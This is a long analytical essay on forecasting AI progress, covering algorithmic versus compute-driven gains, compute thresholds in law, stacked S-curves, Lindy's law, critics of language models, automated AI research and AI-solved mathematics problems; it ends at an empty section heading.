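Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that the whole field shares from the advantages of particular companies. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

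ln(y / (1 − y)) = b0 + b1 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score and C is training compute. "Period" stands for progress that everyone shares, and "developer" for a company's own methods, its "secret sauce". The fitted b1 is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to 69%. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first period, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on November 2024. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year. On the hardest MATH problems the factor was 11, or 4.4-fold a year.

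The figure is even higher for the most efficient models than for the average. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold over the whole period, or nearly sixfold a year. Some of that reduction may come from small models that learned from text written by larger ones, because the formula leaves out the compute used to train the larger models.

The last column below shows how long it would take to gain 12 orders of magnitude at each rate if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year:

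| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Judgement, based mainly on image recognition | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute to reach a given text-prediction loss | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute to reach a given level across benchmarks | 6 | 9.0 |

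The three estimates from language models differ by a factor of two but give dates within three years of one another. This difference affects Cotra's calculation much less than her original choice to rely on image recognition. It would matter more if training compute stopped growing, because algorithms would then have to provide all the growth. Closing the same gap would take 27 years if algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year and 15 years if they improved sixfold.

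The measured rate also depends on how old a recipe researchers compare with today's, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare recipes every few months. If so, compute grows little between comparisons, and the companies' internal figures should include little of the gain that comes only from having more compute. No company has published the data needed to check this.

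### Compute or algorithms at the frontier

Although Mertens and colleagues found rapid algorithmic progress, they attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, because compute grew much more. They estimate that it increased nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, their best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, their best in the last, compared with a factor of 7.5 for algorithmic progress. They also estimate that GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

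That comparison probably exaggerates how fast compute grew at the frontier. Llama 2 70B was far from the strongest model of 2023, since GPT-4 came out four months before it. By the 6ND rule, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has never published the real figure, but that estimate is about 40 times what the largest training runs had probably reached by 2025. At the industry's usual fivefold annual growth, compute would have risen about 14-fold between the two releases. Compute would then account for 57% of the combined contribution of compute and shared progress, instead of 81%.

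Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave nearly the opposite account on 4 December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

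Kaplan's examples show how much a model's ability can change after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are strong evidence that pretraining alone does not determine ability, but weaker evidence that the gains came from algorithms rather than compute, because the later Sonnet models and o3 also used more compute for reinforcement learning and for thinking.

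backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the claim about 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for models in the Opus 4 series, and cut the guess to about a quarter of that after Kaplan's article. Anthropic has not published compute figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot reproduce Kaplan's division of the credit.

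Part of the disagreement comes from the models and years each side considered. Mertens and colleagues' data ends in March 2025, when few reasoning models existed, and their formula counts only pretraining compute. They also had to rely on compute estimates for companies that keep their figures secret. If those estimates are too high, as Kaplan says, their regression attributes some progress to compute that actually came from better methods.

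The same error would affect Epoch AI's measured growth rates. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, algorithms provide 46% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If compute per model only doubled each year and algorithms improved sixfold, the share from algorithms would be 72%, but effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, close to the 10.8-fold growth in the first case. A forecast like Cotra's can therefore be right even if the forecaster has misjudged how much each input contributes, as long as neither input's growth rate changes.

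Compute still matters to forecasts even if Kaplan is right. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company's total compute may then predict its future progress better than the compute used in its latest training run.

### Legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26, some of the world's most capable models fall outside California's definition, though a company that has trained any larger model still has duties under the law. A fixed threshold also misses more capable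 models as algorithms improve. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^26 model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. California's legislature partly anticipated this and wrote into the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Regulators could instead lower the compute threshold, but they would then cover many weaker models and would have to keep lowering it at a rate nobody can measure precisely.

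## Whether long-run trends survive a change of paradigm

A trend can continue through a change of paradigm, although Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's projection irrelevant. When a method stops improving, researchers have a strong reason to look for another. If they find one in time, a curve that covers both methods can stay smooth, and a forecaster who considers only the current method's limits will be too pessimistic.

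### Stacked S-curves

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Suppose each technology in a series raises performance tenfold over ten years and then stops improving. If a successor is ready every time, performance grows by an average of 26% a year for as long as the series lasts, even though each technology in it stops improving after ten years. If one successor comes ten years late, performance stays flat for ten years. A succession of S-curves therefore explains how a long trend can survive, but not why the next technology should arrive on time.

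A trend that depends on two or three large changes can easily stall between them, but delays matter less when progress comes from many small improvements. Amodei says AI companies find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times the compute so regularly that one disappointing idea would hardly affect the total.

Moore's law is the usual example of a trend that lasted. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered the rate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, had 80 billion in 2022. That works out at one doubling every two years for half a century, during which manufacturers replaced the type of transistor more than once. But clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose for decades and then levelled off in about 2005,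 because faster chips overheated. Extrapolating that year worked for transistor counts but not for clock speeds, although both trends had long records and involved chips from the same factories.

Airspeed records also kept rising through several changes of engine, but then stopped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical trends by the research group AI Impacts, puts the average rise at about 26 km/h a year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 jet set a new record, and at about 208 km/h a year afterwards. The American SR-71 spy plane set a record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976 that still stands. Extending the later trend from there would have given a forecast of almost 14,000 km/h by 2026.

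In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, Scott Alexander explains that existing aircraft engines had reached their limit and no country had enough reason to pay for the next kind. The rocket-powered X-15 was faster, reaching about 7,300 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the airspeed record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. A trend can therefore end even when a successor technology is possible.

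### How often trends jump or stall

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years sooner the progress came than it would have at the earlier rate. If a measure had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and was worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. One measure of telecommunications performance had no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that runs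 from the telegraph to optical fibre. The ratings of the best chess programs also had no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. Even AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, though that trend was based on only two years of earlier results.

A trend without jumps can still change its slope or stop. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined 11 series and found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. These series stalled about once in every 26 years of progress and spent 45% of the time on a plateau. At that rate, a trend has about an 8% chance of stalling within two years and a 24% chance within seven.

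Those percentages are rough. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and chose the series as examples of progress stopping. Most of the series concern machines such as tractors and locomotives, whose makers did not multiply their spending every year. AI developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, so they might exhaust a method in far less than 20 years.

Progress sometimes stalled for reasons other than physical limits. Several series stalled during the Second World War, when research priorities changed, and AI Impacts suggests that cheap fuel may have reduced the incentive to make tractors more efficient. Superconductors show how a boom can mislead forecasters. A material discovered in 1987 marked a change in the rate at which the record temperature rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year, but a 27-year plateau began in 1988.

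### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

If a trend is going to level off, it would help to see this coming. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why forecasters usually can't. The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, follows the rule

growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small, the last factor is almost 1 and the growth is practically exponential. Early data therefore provide a good estimate of k and almost no information about L.

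The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start at the same level and the same growth rate.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, the curve with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential. In general, a logistic curve at 3% of its ceiling is about 3% below the exponential, and one at 10% is about 10% below. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect such gaps. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

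Better measurements would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point could not tell them apart. Similarly, when a new product spreads among enthusiasts first, their behaviour may reveal nothing about the people who will buy it later.

Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to predict a slowdown too early. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint of the curve, where growth starts to slow, stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Sandberg and colleagues see the same pattern in repeated predictions that world oil production was about to peak. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970 and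 then declined for decades, until fracking lifted it to new records. The S-curve described production with the older extraction methods well, but it could not have accounted for fracking.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. Tiny differences in the early points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also sees no sign that growth is slowing. That is a reason not to forecast a plateau at a particular date, but it doesn't rule out an S-curve, which would also show no slowing while far below its ceiling.

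### A model with two S-curves

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

They first fitted one S-curve to all of these horizons. Its midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow. They then separated the contribution of the base model from that of reasoning:

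horizon = c1 × b(date) × [1 + c2 × r(date)]

Here b and r are S-curves for base and reasoning ability, c1 and c2 are fitted constants, and r applies only to models trained to reason. The formula multiplies b and r because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. The midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, reasoning then kept overall ability growing, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

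#### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler product of S-curves,

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, k is the number of technologies, and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between their midpoints. Up to time 0, f grows like e^(kx), since each of the k technologies is still growing exponentially. Between the first midpoint and the last, it follows roughly

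exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

so it keeps rising, but the growth rate drops each time a technology passes its midpoint. After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, so it shows what happens if nobody invents another. It provides no evidence about whether somebody will, which is the main question for anyone who believes in stacked S-curves.

The theorem also fits the history of AI poorly in one respect. Growth in its simplified product can only slow, but METR's horizons began to grow faster in 2024. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted allows growth to speed up, because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning models appear. It therefore describes the data better than the simplified product, but the theorem does not cover it.

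#### How well the curves fitted

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, using the same models to which they had fitted them:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning exponentials | 2,875 |

This comparison favours the single S-curve, because the researchers chose its constants to make this same error small. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon instead, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. In the table, a ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is four minutes or two hours, so the result depends largely on the newest models.

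The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their model has more constants than METR's. They call for more evidence that base and reasoning ability multiply, and note that two components leave out much of what drives progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than establish a rigorous one of their own.

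#### What happened next

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after this curve's midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 can never rise much above four and a half hours. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was above that ceiling. METR had enlarged its task set in January, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

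The two-S-curve model stayed consistent with the data for longer because it predicted a plateau only after mid-2026. On 9 June, three days after the fitted midpoint for reasoning, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". METR had tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the human completion times in the new task set are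 estimates, but there was no sign of a plateau four months after the curve should have flattened.

The base model component did no better. An S-curve that passed its midpoint in 2024 can only slow down, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. The long plateau before then is consistent with base ability having levelled off, but gw attributes it to OpenAI's own difficulties rather than a limit of pretraining. As evidence, gw cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

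Cotra's forecasts show the risk of overcorrecting. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed it would be over 100 hours. The November time horizon of a work week is closer to the upper end of her January forecast than to her revised guess, although the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

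### Lindy's law and the choice of a starting date

Alexander treats Ge's paper as the prime example of the common mistake of expecting a trend to level off just when the forecaster happens to be looking at it. His other examples are United Nations forecasts that kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilize, and official energy forecasts that kept expecting the growth of solar power to end. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong in this way. A list of people who expected airspeed records to keep rising after 1976 would illustrate the opposite mistake just as well.

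For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default. If the trend has lasted T years, then

P(trend lasts at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend lasts X years in total, the fraction already over, T/X, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if this fraction is at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

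Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The formula gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, so his figure of 22% for an earlier end is correct. He also writes that we might expect it to continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to very long trends.

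The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

By Alexander's wording, a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. METR (2026) reports that its horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days from 2024. Someone extrapolating the faster rate would naturally count from 2024, which gives a 50% chance of a change within two years. That change could also be another acceleration, since the rule covers changes in either direction.

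The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to wait until a trend has become impressive or started to falter before asking how long it will last. Many more people forecast AI now than in 2019, so a typical forecast comes late in the trend's life to date. If the number of forecasters keeps growing until the trend ends, most forecasts will come near the end, and the formula will overstate the time left.

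Forecasters also know something about the causes. If training compute grew fivefold a year for seven more years, it would reach about 78,000 times its 2026 level, and forecasters can use data on chips, electricity and money to assess whether that is feasible. Alexander agrees that an explicit model is better than Lindy's law when one is available. He is challenging people who confidently expect a plateau without offering such a model, and they cannot answer him by pointing out the formula's weaknesses.

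### Whether a successor would continue the trend

In his other May 2026 essay, for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants the sceptics that language models may never reach human-level general intelligence, and asks how much delay that implies. The essay's 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years matches the formula's result, 3/(9 + 3).

There is very little history to go on. Alexander's list dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and transformers to 2017, so the gaps between advances of at least this size were 43 and 7 years. If such advances arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of one within three years is 35% if the average gap is 7 years, and 11% if it is 25 years, the mean of the two gaps. Two gaps are too few to show which average is closer to the truth. The list also includes only steps that led to today's models,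 so it omits every promising idea that failed.

Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule suggests, because the number of researchers has grown so fast. He also thinks developers would adopt it quickly. They have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep improving, but if improvement stopped, they would try the proposals they already had. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and most of that time went into scaling up. A new method could use the existing data centres immediately, so he expects progress to resume where language models left off and continue at the same rate.

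The arrival of reasoning models partly supports him, since capabilities kept rising while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat. But the growth rate changed. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. A forecaster who correctly expected exponential growth to continue could still have been wrong by a factor of more than 20 after two years.

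### What the critics think is missing

How smoothly a new paradigm would take over depends on what it has to add. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing element is learning that never stops. Today's models normally keep the same weights after training. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, the two describe agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. For the same reason, they consider synthetic training data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

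The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a network already knows. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method from his research group that regularly resets a few of a network's least-used units. The method was designed to keep networks able to learn new things after long training. That is a separate problem from retaining old knowledge, so the method's success is only indirect evidence that forgetting can be cured.

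Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, thinks AI needs a model of the physical world so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. It would learn this model largely from video and other sensory data. Such a system would still use deep learning, but it would predict abstract features of a scene instead of the next token. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because he doubts that networks alone can reason reliably.

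Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in late 2025 that the years of simply scaling a known recipe were over and that the field had returned to an age of research. He thinks the central problem is that models generalize much worse than people, who need far fewer examples to learn a skill.

Steven Byrnes expects a successor to language models that learns more like the human brain, working things out for itself instead of starting by imitating human text. He thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little more research and modest compute. That would undermine Alexander's conclusion, because the trend in language models would be almost no help in predicting when the successor would arrive or how fast it would improve.

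These critics disagree about what to build, and the strongest general models of late 2026 are still language models. Their proposals also differ in how much they could use existing resources. A better way of generalizing from text could use existing data and data centres immediately, but an agent that learns from events in the real world has to wait for those events, however many chips it has. Developers may also add continual learning to language models gradually, as they did with reinforcement learning. Experience from use would then become another input, and the change might look smooth.

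### Fast progress that is not general

Other sceptics accept that the trend will continue but doubt that it measures progress towards general intelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large systems of AI chips within a few years, which would make experiments much easier and models much cheaper to run. But Lambert does not expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature", and expects much of the near-term progress to come from using more inference compute with existing tools.

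Some of METR's results from November support this distinction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap is also large for work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

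Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Faisal reports that on METR's evaluation-design task, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has few tasks of this kind, so the rate of progress on them is hard to estimate.

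Naam's data cover the growth of OpenAI's real-world horizon as well as its level. Between June and October 2026, the horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. One possible reason is that employees give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Testing each new generation of models on the same set of hard-to-check tasks would distinguish this effect from a real slowdown.

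## AI systems that do AI research as the next change of inputs

Human researchers found nearly all the improvements that kept AI's long-run trends going, and AI companies kept hiring more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' headcount has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out. While this labour grew steadily, forecasters could leave it out of their formulas, just as a forecaster in the invented example could fit the score to C alone while R grew along with C.

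AI may now break that regularity. A company can add automated researchers by running more copies of a model or by making each copy cheaper to run. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

### When progress speeds up

A simplified growth equation for algorithmic progress is

g = k × L^a × E^(1−a) / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, g is its yearly growth rate, L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments and k is a constant. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, and β sets how fast new ideas get harder to find. For example, removing repeated passages from web text was an easy gain that researchers could make only once.

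If L and E stay fixed, every doubling of A divides g by 2^β, so steady progress requires growing inputs. Tadepalli's central estimates of yearly growth, in natural logarithms, are 0.86 for research labour and 0.92 for efficiency. If labour were the only input (a = 1), a constant g would imply β = 0.86/0.92, or about 0.93.

Now suppose AI does all the labour, and doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of A then multiplies g by 2^(a−β), so progress speeds up if a > β and slows down if a < β. Every case in the table starts at Tadepalli's current rate and holds the number of chips fixed.

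| Assumptions | Effect of each doubling of A on g | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters, β = 0.53 | 39% faster | 2.2 |
| Only labour matters, β = 0.93 | 5% faster | 6.1 |
| Constant growth, for comparison | None | 7.5 |
| Labour and experiments matter equally, β = 0.93 | 26% slower | 48 |

(The β of 0.53 corresponds to one of the more optimistic published estimates for language models.)

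In the last case compute is the bottleneck, because more and more researchers share the same experiments. If the company keeps adding compute, progress settles at a rate of (1−a)/(β−a) times the growth rate of E instead of fading away. A company that tripled its experiment compute every year would eventually improve its algorithms about 3.5-fold a year. But the 0.93 is probably too low for this case, because experiment compute also grew in the past and must have contributed to past progress.

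Compute could also limit research more than the equation implies. In the equation, extra labour always helps a little, but Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how well labour can replace research compute range from not at all to very well. If labour can't replace compute, adding researchers doesn't help once a company has more ideas than it can test. Running smaller experiments is a poor solution, since they can miss improvements, like the transformer, that help mainly at large scale.

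### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's own model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show when experiments would become the bottleneck. Its strength is that it separates two meanings of "more AI labour". Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

Both matter because research tasks depend on one another. With unlimited AI labour, research output still cannot exceed

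human labour / (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most 5.9 times the output of the human researchers alone, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the limits are only 2 and 10. Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI could do 90% of the tasks but the company's chips could run only as many automated researchers as it has people, output could at most double.

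For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, improvements in both efficiency and capability must outpace the rising difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios that must each exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability ratio, 3.45, comes from METR's time horizons and task lengths, assuming that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

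Both central estimates meet their conditions, though the efficiency estimate does so only narrowly. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an "intelligence explosion", because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

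Those estimates of efficiency progress differ widely. One, based on the price of running open models at a fixed level of ability, gives a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Another, which counts only the gains in Gundlach's experiments that did not depend on scale, gives a 2.6-fold improvement over eleven years. Using that estimate alone would lower the efficiency ratio to about 0.1. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, so the central 1.07 is partly a compromise between figures that imply different conclusions about whether the loop could sustain itself.

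The model could overestimate or underestimate the chance of acceleration. Adding experiments to it might make acceleration less likely. But in the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as an efficiency gain.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is more sceptical, estimating that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that AI is improving AI but does not expect a fast takeoff. Schulman gave a practical reason in Patel's September interview: a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgement is weak or it cannot check itself. O'Neill argued that progress is also limited by how far the current recipe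 of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is small, even a huge automated workforce would soon run out of improvements within that recipe.

### How much research AI does already

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. In October 2026, its agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on these tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increases may not be due to better agents alone.

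Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average of 46% can therefore hide tasks that still depend on people, and in Tadepalli's model those tasks limit the whole research process.

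Agent use grew even faster than success. At list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI notes that part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models. If use kept growing at that pace, it would reach about $780,000 a day within a year, so this is another input whose early growth cannot last.

More agents may mean more experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This count is little evidence about E in the equation, though, because agents could be running many small experiments on the same chips.

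A survey question gives a rough idea of how labour and compute compare. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the coding agents. If both sacrifices exactly cancel the benefit of the agents, then in the growth equation

benefit = (1/0.6)^a = (1/0.7)^(1−a)

which gives an a of 0.41 and a benefit of about 1.23. Agents would then raise research output by 23%, and compute would matter somewhat more than labour. These are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and the two medians may come from different people. Still, an a of 0.41 is far below the 0.93 that the equation requires for acceleration on a fixed number of chips.

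### Mathematics as a measured break

Mathematics shows how a trend can change when AI supplies the labour. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

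Extending the long-run average of less than one problem a year would have given a forecast of at most one solved in the six months. Extending the rate from the record year would have given two, a sixteenth of the actual number. If problems were solved independently at that record rate, the probability of ten or more being solved in six months would be about one in 20,000.

The count of resolved problems could not show AI's earlier improvement, just as a benchmark cannot show progress among early models that all score zero, but other measures did. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A forecaster could not have predicted from this when famous problems would be solved, but it was a reason to stop relying on the rate at which humans had solved them.

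The change also went beyond finding exceptions that people had overlooked. About a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a batch of results that OpenAI released in October on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The work was cheap, with a computing cost that the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

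AI research may not see the same jump. A proof needs no experiments, and a computer can often check it, so mathematics is close to the case in which only labour matters. An AI researcher with an idea for training, however, has to wait for chips to test it on. Parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making a given calculation run faster, may change more abruptly than parts that require large training runs.

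The new rate in mathematics is no safer to extrapolate. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months, and the trend would have to stop. It may slow before then, because both people and AI have so far failed to solve the problems that remain.

### Forecasts of the change

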